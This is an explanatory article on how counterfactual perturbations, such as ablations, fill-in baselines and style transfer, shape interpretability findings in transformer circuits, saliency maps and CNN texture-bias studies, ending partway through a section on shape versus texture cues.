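# How the choice of counterfactual perturbation shapes interpretability conclusions

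## What is a counterfactual perturbation, and which kinds do interpretability studies use?

A counterfactual perturbation is a deliberate change to a neural network's input, or to the numbers inside the network, made to see how the output changes. It is a central experimental tool of interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute and what information they rely on. For example, if a researcher blanks out the ears in a photograph of a dog and an image classifier no longer labels it "dog", the ears probably mattered to the original label.

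Removing the ears from an image means replacing them with something else, because every pixel must hold some number. The same is true of a network's internal values. Replacing the ears with grey pixels, blurred pixels or pixels from another photograph makes three different experiments, which can lead to different conclusions about the same classifier.

### The parts of a transformer

Interpretability research on language models mostly concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called its embedding. A forward pass is one run of the text through the network, from input to output. The activations of any part of the network are the numbers it outputs during that pass. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score,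 called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Each position in the text also has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Layers add to this list and do not replace it. A layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which works on each position separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a homely example: attention heads bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP block there combines them into a representation of the bridge. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole arrangement as a sum, leaving aside a rescaling step:

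residual stream after a layer = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

Transformers suit this kind of experiment in large part because of this sum. A researcher can replace one term with another and run the later layers on the new total. Any part of the model that a researcher can replace this way, whether a head, an MLP block or a neuron, is called a component. Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total.

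### Three kinds of claim and one procedure

A saliency study produces a map that marks each pixel or word by how much the prediction depended on it. Barez and colleagues point out that such a map indicates which parts of the input influenced the answer, but not how the model processed them.

Circuit studies examine the model's internals. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections, and the claim is that this subset carries out some behaviour, such as comparing two numbers, while the rest of the network contributes little to it.

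A concept study makes a claim about something a person could name, such as the colour red or the gender of a pronoun. The claim may be only that researchers can read the concept from the model's activations, or it may be the stronger claim that the model uses the concept. Only an intervention can support the stronger claim, because a layer may contain information that no later layer uses.

Whatever the claim, the test runs much the same way. The researcher chooses a target, chooses a replacement, reruns the model with the replacement in place, and measures how far the output has moved:

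effect of the target = score of the normal run − score of the run with the replacement

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an example in which a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces the output of one MLP block with that block's output from the Louvre run. If the model's prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the block carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every block shows roughly where the model handles landmarks.

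### The indirect object identification task

Much of what researchers know about ablation comes from one grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small performs it. The clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, is a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The corrupted prompt uses the same template with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name is the correct answer here because none is repeated.

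Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. The three main classes are duplicate token heads, which detect that John has already appeared; S-inhibition heads, which turn attention away from John (the S stands for subject); and name mover heads, which copy the remaining name. This circuit has become the standard test case for perturbation methods. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, called it the most studied language model circuit in the literature, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) was still using the task as its benchmark in May 2026. Researchers disagree about the circuit even though it is about as easy a case as a real language model offers.

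The usual score on this task is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name (here Mary) minus the logit of the wrong one (John). Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the logits, a difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since a sentence can also continue with words that are not names.

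One reason to prefer the logit difference is that a component that only signals "a name comes next" raises both logits equally, so its effect cancels out. Logits also suit the network's additive structure. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Researchers often rescale the score so that 0 means the level of the corrupted run and 1 the level of the clean run:

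share recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

On this measure, however, damage to the model can look like partial recovery. If the corrupted prompt replaces the second John with a second Mary, the model strongly favours John. A patch that only damages the model then pushes the two names towards equal odds, which moves the score back towards its value on the original prompt.

### The perturbation families

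Perturbations fall into families according to how they choose the replacement.

| Family | What goes in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Set one head's output to zero while the model processes the John and Mary sentence |
| Mean ablation | The average over a stated set of inputs | Give the head its average output over many three-name sentences |
| Resample ablation | The value from another input | Give the head the output it had on the Gary, Nora and Naomi sentence |
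| Noise | The original plus random numbers | Add random numbers to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" |
| Style transfer | The same shapes in another texture | Redraw a photograph of a cat with the skin of an elephant |
| Text edit | Different words | Turn "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" |

Optimal ablation, a newer method, inserts a constant as mean ablation does, but chooses the one that harms the model's output least. Saliency studies use the term "baseline" for whatever replaces the missing pixels or features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists zeros, blurring and random draws from the data among the common choices.

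Zero, mean and resample ablation usually act on activations. Style transfer and text edits change the input, so their effects pass through the whole network. Researchers can add noise anywhere, but in language models they typically add a large amount to the embeddings of a few key words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), for example, used noise with three times the spread of the embeddings.

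One family of perturbation can also depend on another. Resampling a head's output requires a second sentence, so a resample ablation involves all the same choices as a text edit. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the same IOI sentence. Swapping the order of the first two names tests whether a component tracks which name is the indirect object or only that name's position. Replacing the repeated John with Alice tests whether the component responds to the repetition of a name.

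Mean ablation also requires choosing which inputs to average over. Averaging removes information that varies across those inputs and keeps information that is constant. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would have kept the information that a name repeats, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They averaged within each template to preserve information about grammar. They avoided zeros because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average activation as a constant offset.

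Interpretability studies follow no single convention for perturbations. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) found that some projects replace values with zeros, some with means, and some with values from a second input. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies on six points of method, including the replacement value, the size of the parts and the token positions, and found that no two studies matched on all six.

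### Leaving the natural distribution

A replacement can put the network into a state that it never enters on its own. The natural distribution is the distribution of inputs or activations when the model runs on ordinary data without intervention. A point outside the region this distribution occupies is off-manifold.

Shuffling one feature's values among the data points, while leaving the other features alone, can create combinations that never occur in the data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) plots two features with a correlation of 0.95, and the points form a narrow band along the diagonal. If one feature is shuffled, each value is still ordinary on its own, but the points spread across the square and into corners where there was no data. In a table about people, the same shuffle can produce children who are retired,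 or someone who finished high school before being born. The training data contains no such people, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations. Importance scores based on shuffling are known to exaggerate the role of correlated features, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) attributes this error to extrapolation.

Activations can leave their natural region in the same way, even when every number comes from a genuine run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, using the example of a disc. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers and its natural activations fill a disc of radius *r*. Measured from the centre, the rightmost activation is at (*r*, 0) and the top one is at (0, *r*). Patching the top activation's vertical value into the rightmost activation gives (*r*, *r*),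 which is about 1.41*r* from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough such patches, the same thing happens for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

Zero ablation sets an activation to the origin, regardless of where the model's natural activations lie. Mean ablation sets it to their mean, which lies among them if they form a disc but in the empty middle if they form a ring. Resampling replaces a component's whole output with one it produces on another sentence. The component does reach that value, but the rest of the network is still processing the original sentence, so the combination may never occur naturally. Editing the text into another ordinary sentence, with no further intervention, keeps every activation natural.

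An off-manifold state does not necessarily invalidate a result. Grant and colleagues distinguish divergences that have no downstream effect from those that activate normally inactive pathways. They criticize researchers for routinely assuming that the altered states are realistic, often without checking.

### Breaking a run and restoring one

Perturbations can run in two directions. A researcher can start from a working run and damage a component to see whether the behaviour stops, which tests whether the component is necessary. A researcher can also start from a corrupted run and restore one component's clean activation to see whether the behaviour returns, which tests whether the component is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda call these tests noising and denoising, which is a little confusing because neither requires random noise.

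The necessity and sufficiency tests can disagree about which components matter. If an output needs two components at once, damaging either one breaks it, so the necessity test finds both. The sufficiency test misses them because restoring only one doesn't recover the output. When either component is enough on its own, restoring one does recover the output, but damaging one changes nothing because the other still produces it. GPT-2 small contains something close to this second arrangement. Wang and colleagues found backup name mover heads that take over the copying only when a researcher knocks out the regular name movers, so a necessity test makes the regular heads look less important than they are.

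Calling an activation "sufficient" is also a weaker claim than it seems. A clean activation from a late layer already contains the results of all the clean processing before it, so restoring it may bring the behaviour back even though earlier components did most of the computation.

To test a whole circuit, researchers commonly ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely its output alone matches the full model's, as measured by a stated test. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and it is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

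### When perturbations disagree

With so many perturbations to choose from, conflicting results are unsurprising, and in some cases both results can be right. For example, patching the Colosseum run with activations from an Italian translation of the same sentence picks out components that handle language, while patching it with activations from the Louvre sentence picks out components that handle landmarks. Miller and colleagues take this view of circuits in general, arguing that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform.

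Other conflicts look more like error. Zhang and Nanda suspect that heavy random noise breaks the mechanisms under study, in which case the results describe a malfunctioning model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) caution in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, but not that the behaviour happens only in that circuit. Published claims often go further, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that researchers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution implicit. A reader who meets two conflicting results therefore has to work out whether one of the perturbations is wrong or the two measure different things.

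## How does the fill-in value change what a saliency map says and how it is graded?

Many saliency methods score a feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by removing it and measuring how much the prediction changes. Two ways of removing the same feature can give different results because they test different things. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, named these methods removal-based explanations and identified 26 of them. Each method requires a choice of how to remove features, which output to measure, and how to combine the measurements into one score per feature.

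Removing a feature means replacing it, so the fill-in value affects the saliency map. It also affects the grade researchers give the map, because the usual tests remove pixels too.

### Three ways to fill a gap

Suppose a hospital's model predicts a patient's risk from age, height and weight, and a researcher wants to know what it would predict without the weight. The simplest method is to replace the weight with a fixed baseline, such as zero or the average weight of all patients. Marginal removal instead draws weights at random from the whole patient population and averages the predictions. Conditional removal does the same but draws only from patients of the same age and height. Marginal removal can therefore give a four-year-old a weight of 90 kg, which conditional removal rules out.

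Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write all three conventions as one formula:

prediction from the kept features = average of f(kept values, filled-in values), with the filled-in values drawn from a distribution q

For a fixed default, q puts all its weight on one value. For marginal removal, q is the overall distribution of the removed features, and for conditional removal it is their distribution given the kept features.

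A fixed default is easy to compute but often arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model that takes a person's height, weight and gender, with a default of zero. If men are coded as 0, a man's gender gets no credit for his prediction, but if men are coded as 1, his gender scores −10 in an equivalent model that makes the same prediction. Using averages instead avoids this problem, but the average person in such a table is half male and half female. In images, a pixel that already has the fill-in colour scores zero because replacing it changes nothing, so a black patch gets no credit in a map made with a black fill-in, even if the classifier depends on it.

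Some popular techniques do not fully remove the values they are meant to remove. Covert and colleagues require that the output no longer depend on the removed values. Blurring fails this requirement because a large object, such as a mountain, remains visible after blurring.

### The same prediction, credited two ways

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Chen and colleagues (2022) explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average increase in profit when that employee arrives, across all possible orders of arrival. In a saliency study, the employees are the features, and the profit is the prediction from the features kept so far. SHAP, a widely used software package, computes scores of this kind.

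Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small example to show how much the fill-in matters. A model has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. In the data the two are always equal, and both values are equally common. The model simply returns the first input:

f(x1, x2) = x1

At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, while the average output over the data is 0.5. That leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features. The division depends on what the model predicts from each set of kept features:

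| Features kept | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x2 is kept. Marginal removal draws x1 at random, so half the draws are 0 and the average is 0.5. Conditional removal draws x1 only from cases where x2 is 1, and x1 is also 1 in all of those cases.

With two features there are two orders of arrival, so each credit is an average of two increases:

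marginal credit of x1 = ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5

marginal credit of x2 = ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

conditional credit of x1 = ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

conditional credit of x2 = ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

Marginal removal gives all the credit to x1, while conditional removal splits it evenly between x1 and x2. If removed features are set to a fixed default instead, the credit depends on the default. A default of zero for both features gives x1 a credit of 1 and x2 a credit of 0, and a default of one gives both 0.

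All of these numbers are calculated correctly. Marginal credit shows which inputs the function uses, and x2 is not one of them. Conditional credit measures how much learning a feature's value tells us about the output, and here x2 is exactly as informative as x1. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two conventions agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

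### Which convention is right?

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal removal on causal grounds. They distinguish a feature of the world, such as a person's actual weight, from the number entered into the model. Actual weight may be related to height and age, but the entered number affects only the output. Measuring that effect means changing the number while letting the other inputs vary as they usually do, which is what marginal removal does. On this view, a feature that the model never uses should get no credit. SHAP was originally defined with conditional removal, and marginal removal served as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was the right method and argued against attempts to correct it.

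Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the purpose. For someone refused a loan, the lender's model is what matters. They trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default, then let each hypothetical applicant reset up to ten features to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when the features were ranked by marginal credit. But the test used the same kind of fill-in as marginal credit, so this result was almost inevitable. In a linear model, a feature's marginal credit is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the score moves when the applicant resets that feature.

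A biologist uses the model only to learn about genes. Chen and colleagues (2020) took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional credit recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal credit did, because it also credits genes that the model dropped. Marginal credit also improved when they replaced Lasso with a method that spreads weight across correlated genes, so part of the difference came from the choice of model.

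Conditional removal can also give credit to a feature the model never received. The same paper describes a model of five-year mortality fitted to 25,535 people using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional removal gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because it correlates with the features that were. This is useful to an auditor who suspects that a model reconstructs a protected trait from other columns, but misleading to anyone who reads the scores as a list of the model's inputs.

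The main objection to marginal removal is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur. In the two-feature example, it evaluates the model at (1, 0) and (0, 1), although the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1). A second model that returns x2 agrees with the first on every input that occurs. Marginal removal nevertheless gives the two features credits of 0.5 and 0 in the first model and 0 and 0.5 in the second, only because the models differ on impossible inputs. Conditional removal gives each feature 0.25 in both models. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that two models that agree on all realistic inputs must get the same conditional scores, whereas their marginal and baseline scores are guaranteed to match only if the models agree on all inputs.

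This gap makes manipulation possible. Lin and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers altered models so that SHAP no longer revealed the models' reliance on a sensitive feature. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that when all the data lie on the line x1 = x2, whoever sets the model's values off that line can shape the marginal explanations for points on it. This is a risk for an auditor who uses marginal removal on a model from an untrusted supplier.

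Conditional removal is hard in practice because nobody knows the conditional distributions. Chen and colleagues (2022) give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet, which may match only one person in the data set. Researchers therefore train a second model to supply or imitate the missing distribution, and its errors end up in the explanation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats both the need for this second model and the unrealistic inputs of marginal removal as serious problems for the whole Shapley approach. Covert and colleagues still favour conditional removal, arguing that it is the only convention consistent with the axioms of probability.

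Much of the dispute is about whether a model's behaviour on impossible inputs shows what the model relies on. If a person can change one number on a form and leave the rest alone, the model may soon receive the "impossible" input, and marginal removal describes what would happen. When two features can't vary separately, as with neighbouring pixels of a clear sky, whether the model relies on one or the other makes no difference in ordinary use.

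### Grading a map by deletion and insertion

Different attribution methods often produce quite different explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Researchers therefore want to know which method is most faithful. No one has the correct saliency map for a real network, so the standard tests check whether the features a map ranks highly affect the output.

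The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Replace the top few with a fill-in value and record the classifier's score for the original class.
3. Replace the next few, record the score again, and continue until nothing of the image remains.
4. Plot the scores and measure the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, a good map ranks the important pixels first, so replacing them lowers the model's score quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill-in and restores the most important pixels first, so a good map produces a large area. Because both tests need a fill-in value, the choice of value affects both the map and its grade.

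A model with two inputs is enough to show the problem:

f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + x2

The output is 1.3 at the input (0.1, 1). Suppose one researcher perturbs each feature by setting it to zero, and another by adding random noise between 0 and 1, which averages 0.5.

| Perturbation | Average change from perturbing x1 | Average change from perturbing x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Add noise with mean 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

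Zeroing x2 changes the output more than zeroing x1, because x1 is already close to zero. Adding noise to x1 changes the output more than adding it to x2, because x1 has the larger weight. Judged by the size of the change, a map that ranks x2 first is therefore right under zeroing and wrong under noise, even though the model is the same in both tests.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tried to prove this for linear models in general. They compared six attribution methods. Two, Saliency and SmoothGrad, reduce to the weights of a linear model, so both would rank x1 first here. The other four (gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE) rank features by weight multiplied by value, which puts x2 first. One proposition correctly states that these four get the best possible deletion score when the fill-in is zero. This is unsurprising, since in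 this setting all four measure importance by comparison with zero.

Their other proposition states that Saliency and SmoothGrad get the best deletion score when the perturbation adds uniform noise. This is wrong as written, because a lower total is a better deletion score, and adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. In the example, perturbing x1 first, which is Saliency's order, gives outputs of 2.8 and then 3.3, a total of 6.1. Perturbing x2 first gives 1.8 and then 3.3, a better total of 5.1. For positive weights, the proposition becomes true if the test scores the size of the change and ignores its direction. The general point still holds with this change, but the published proof does not show that the ranking by ordinary deletion score reverses between these two fill-ins.

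### What happens in a real image classifier

The stronger evidence in *Back to the Baseline* is experimental. Picard and colleagues graded more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 fill-ins. Some fill-ins were single colours, such as black or the average colour of the data set. Others were random noise or pixels shuffled from elsewhere in the image, and two scrambled the image's spatial frequencies.

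The deletion rankings changed markedly with the fill-in, so a researcher who wanted a particular method to win could often have found a fill-in that favoured it. The insertion rankings were much steadier, but Picard and colleagues argue that they were steady for a bad reason.

The researchers measured how unfamiliar each partly filled image was to the classifier by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from fairly natural images. This is because deletion starts with an ordinary photograph, and much of the area under its curve accumulates before the class score collapses. Insertion starts with only fill-in, so it favours the map that soonest produces an image similar to the training data. Even if eleven fill-ins produce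 the same insertion ranking, that ranking may not show which pixels the classifier uses on a normal photograph.

Picard and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods with 10 fill-ins and found that the insertion score minus the deletion score still depends on the fill-in, although an earlier study had proposed this difference as a stable alternative. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still uses this difference to measure faithfulness, though it also checks how different perturbation choices change the scores. On a vision transformer, Picard and colleagues found the deletion rankings just as unstable as on ResNet50 and the insertion rankings somewhat less stable.

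### The search for a neutral fill-in

A good fill-in should remove the information in a region and leave the image looking natural to the classifier. Picard and colleagues found that, among existing fill-ins, those that erased more information, as measured by the drop in the classifier's logits, also pushed the images further off-manifold. The fill-ins were also not neutral. ResNet50 has never learned that a grey square, for example, means "missing", and it often assigned images consisting only of fill-in to some class with high confidence.

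One remedy is to have a generative model paint in something plausible, which amounts to conditional removal for images. Picard and colleagues object that this can give a correct map a poor grade. They use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The map correctly marks the snow as important, and the deletion test removes it. The generative model then infers a winter scene from the rest of the image and paints the snow back in, so the classifier's score barely changes. The same thing happened in the two-feature example, where conditional removal recovered x1 from x2.

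They propose building a separate fill-in for each classifier. They search for an image that drives the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer to zero, so that the final layer's output depends only on its constant terms. To keep the image from looking too strange, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the data set and adjust only how the frequencies line up. The images differed greatly across nine models, which supports the view that no single image is empty for every network.

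This fill-in removed information with less departure from the training distribution than the standard ones did, but it is still a partial solution. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. The search also constrains only the complete fill-in image, while a deletion test pastes pieces of that image into a photograph. Finally, treating zero activation as "no information" is a choice of baseline, which is as open to dispute inside a network as at its input.

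### Retraining the model or dropping the patch

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues pointed out that a classifier may fail on an image with missing pixels because it lacks the missing information or because its training data included no such images. Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the top-ranked pixels across the data set and trains a new model on the modified images, so that the training data includes the fill-in. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) recount in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings on this test.

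Although retraining solves one problem, the new model may rely on different pixels from the original. Chen and colleagues (2022) criticize attribution methods that train a separate model for each set of features for the same reason. Later work found that fixed fill-in values could still confound evaluations. This motivated a successor, ROAD (remove and debias), which uses fill-ins closer to the natural distribution.

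Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token, much as a language model treats a word. A researcher can therefore remove a patch without choosing replacement pixels, either by leaving out its token or by blocking the rest of the network from attending to it. Jain and colleagues (2022) used the term "missingness bias" for the distortion that fill-in pixels cause and, as Picard and colleagues note, found removal somewhat better defined in these models. Leaving out a patch is still a perturbation, and a model trained only on complete images may respond to the gap itself.

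### A test on breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues compared these options on 1,022 breast MRI samples, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer on 792 of the samples. It classified 57% of the 116 test samples correctly, which is modest for a three-way choice. They then used deletion to grade several attribution methods, removing patches in four ways. Three filled the patch with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan, and the fourth, attention masking, blocked the patch from the transformer's attention computation.

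Some of their deletion scores appear below, with a random ordering of the patches for comparison. Lower is better.

| Ranking of patches | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

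Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM lead under every perturbation that Poolpol and colleagues tested, and the order between them could easily be chance. Gradient Attention Rollout comes first with black patches and Grad-CAM with white or lowest-intensity ones, but the margins are between 0.001 and 0.010 and the confidence intervals overlap. The two tie with attention masking. The paper concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the perturbation, but its results support a weaker claim about these two.

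The perturbation had a much clearer effect on whether the test could distinguish a good map from a random one. With black patches, the best method beat a random ordering by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best method's margin was 0.176. The black value lay far outside the range of intensities in the scans, so a few black patches probably disrupted the classifier wherever they fell. Filling patches with the lowest intensity in each scan, a value the scan does contain, gave a margin of 0.153, nearly as large as with attention masking. A researcher who had used only black patches might have concluded that saliency maps are worthless for this model.

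Comparing against a random ordering is therefore an easy and useful check on the test itself. If random patches score as well as chosen ones, we can learn little from the test about any map. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient, because a perturbation can produce large differences in score between methods and still favour one of them for the wrong reason.

### Do better grades help anyone?

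A good deletion score does not guarantee that an explanation helps the people who use it to make decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested eight removal conventions for Shapley values under matched conditions. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with a model's risk score and an explanation, or with no explanation. The study collected 3,735 case reviews across five tabular datasets.

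Several conventions made participants more confident, but none reliably made them more accurate. Compared with showing no explanation, conditional removal raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, and a baseline of average values raised them by 49%. The zero baseline had the best average deletion score of the eight conventions, although the spreads overlapped, and participants rated its explanations the least clear. They gave the best clarity ratings to marginal removal with each missing feature drawn independently, which had a middling deletion score. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend deletion scores for debugging but warn against using them to predict whether an explanation will help its reader.

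## Are image classifiers biased towards texture, or does style transfer make them look so?

In 2018, experiments with style transfer, which can put an elephant's skin on a cat, led to the well-known claim that image classifiers recognise objects mainly by texture, while people recognise them by shape. Other researchers have since tested the claim with other perturbations and reached different answers, often about the same network.

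The claim is about convolutional neural networks (CNNs) such as ResNet50, which scan an image with small filters and combine the results over many layers. Most of the networks below were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### How to put elephant skin on a cat

Style transfer needs two photographs and an image network that has already been trained. It works in three steps:

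1. Run the cat photograph through the network and save the activations, which record what features appear and where.
2. Run a close-up of elephant skin through the network and calculate how strongly each pair of features occurs together, summed over the whole image.
3. Adjust the pixels of a third image until its activations resemble the cat's and its feature pairs resemble the elephant skin's.

The values in the second step form the Gram matrix:

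entry for features i and j = sum over all positions of (feature i × feature j)

Because of the sum, the matrix contains no information about where anything was in the image. "Texture" here roughly means the statistics of a surface without its layout. The network's own features define those statistics, and the method applies them to the whole picture, including the background.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 such images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures. Both came from the same 16 everyday categories, with five images for each pairing of shape and texture categories. For man-made things, the texture was often many objects of the same kind, such as rows of bottles. The four CNNs in the study had classified every source photograph correctly.

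The researchers had first tried simpler perturbations, such as black silhouettes and edge drawings, and the CNNs did much worse on these than people did. But CNNs trained on photographs had never seen such drawings, so they could have failed because the images were unfamiliar, not because they made little use of shape. Style transfer keeps the image closer to a photograph and combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, so researchers call it a cue-conflict test.

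The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Ten people had a shape bias of 95.9%. The CNNs scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). When the researchers told another group to ignore shape and choose the texture, the group's answers still leaned substantially towards shape.

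Geirhos and colleagues attributed the texture bias of CNNs to their training data rather than their design. They used style transfer to render every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary ImageNet. They also tested a CNN that can only process patches of 9 by 9 pixels. On ordinary ImageNet, the correct class was among its top five answers 70% of the time, so a network can do fairly well on that task without processing whole objects.

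### The area that the texture covers

In a style-transfer image, the texture fills the frame, while the object's shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, painted the background of the original cue-conflict images white, then shrank the textured object. They used an ordinary ResNet50 throughout and changed only the test images.

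The table gives their shape-bias scores and the share of all images on which ResNet50 gave the shape answer. Each share is the score multiplied by the percentage of images on which ResNet50 gave either the shape or the texture answer.

| Test images | Shape answer | Texture answer | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| White background | 44% | 22% | 34% | 66% |
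| White background, half size | 50% | 7% | 43% | 88% |
| White background, quarter size | 38% | 5% | 57% | 89% |

Wolff and Wolff found that painting out the background alone made a texture-biased network shape-biased. As they gradually faded the original background back in, the network's preference for texture increased. They explain the effect of shrinking an object geometrically, since halving its size halves the length of its outline but leaves only a quarter of its textured area.

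The white background weakens the texture cue, but it also strengthens the shape cue by making the outline stand out. When Wolff and Wolff put the cut-out objects on a landscape instead, the shape bias was 55%, still far above 21% but lower than on the white background.

The quality of the shape cue also matters. Geirhos and colleagues had run a similar control, filling plain silhouettes with texture and leaving the surroundings white. Their CNNs still leaned towards texture, though less than before. Wolff and Wolff suggest that this is because a silhouette has no inner contours, while style transfer preserves some of them. CNNs therefore appear biased towards texture or shape depending on which of two reasonable methods is used to draw a cat made of elephant skin.

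Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks on synthetic images, each containing two features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle. When an image combined features from different classes, the networks tended to classify it by the feature that covered more pixels. Swapping the features' sizes reversed the result, whether the features were shapes, textures or colours. These images are much simpler than photographs, but the results show that a cue-conflict score can depend on the size of the cues in the test set.

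### Removing one cue at a time

A classifier could follow texture whenever texture and shape disagree and still do well without texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs instead of setting cues against each other. They also objected that the textures transferred in the 2018 test carried colour and pieces of contour, and that the human participants answered by clicking on icons of each category's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape.

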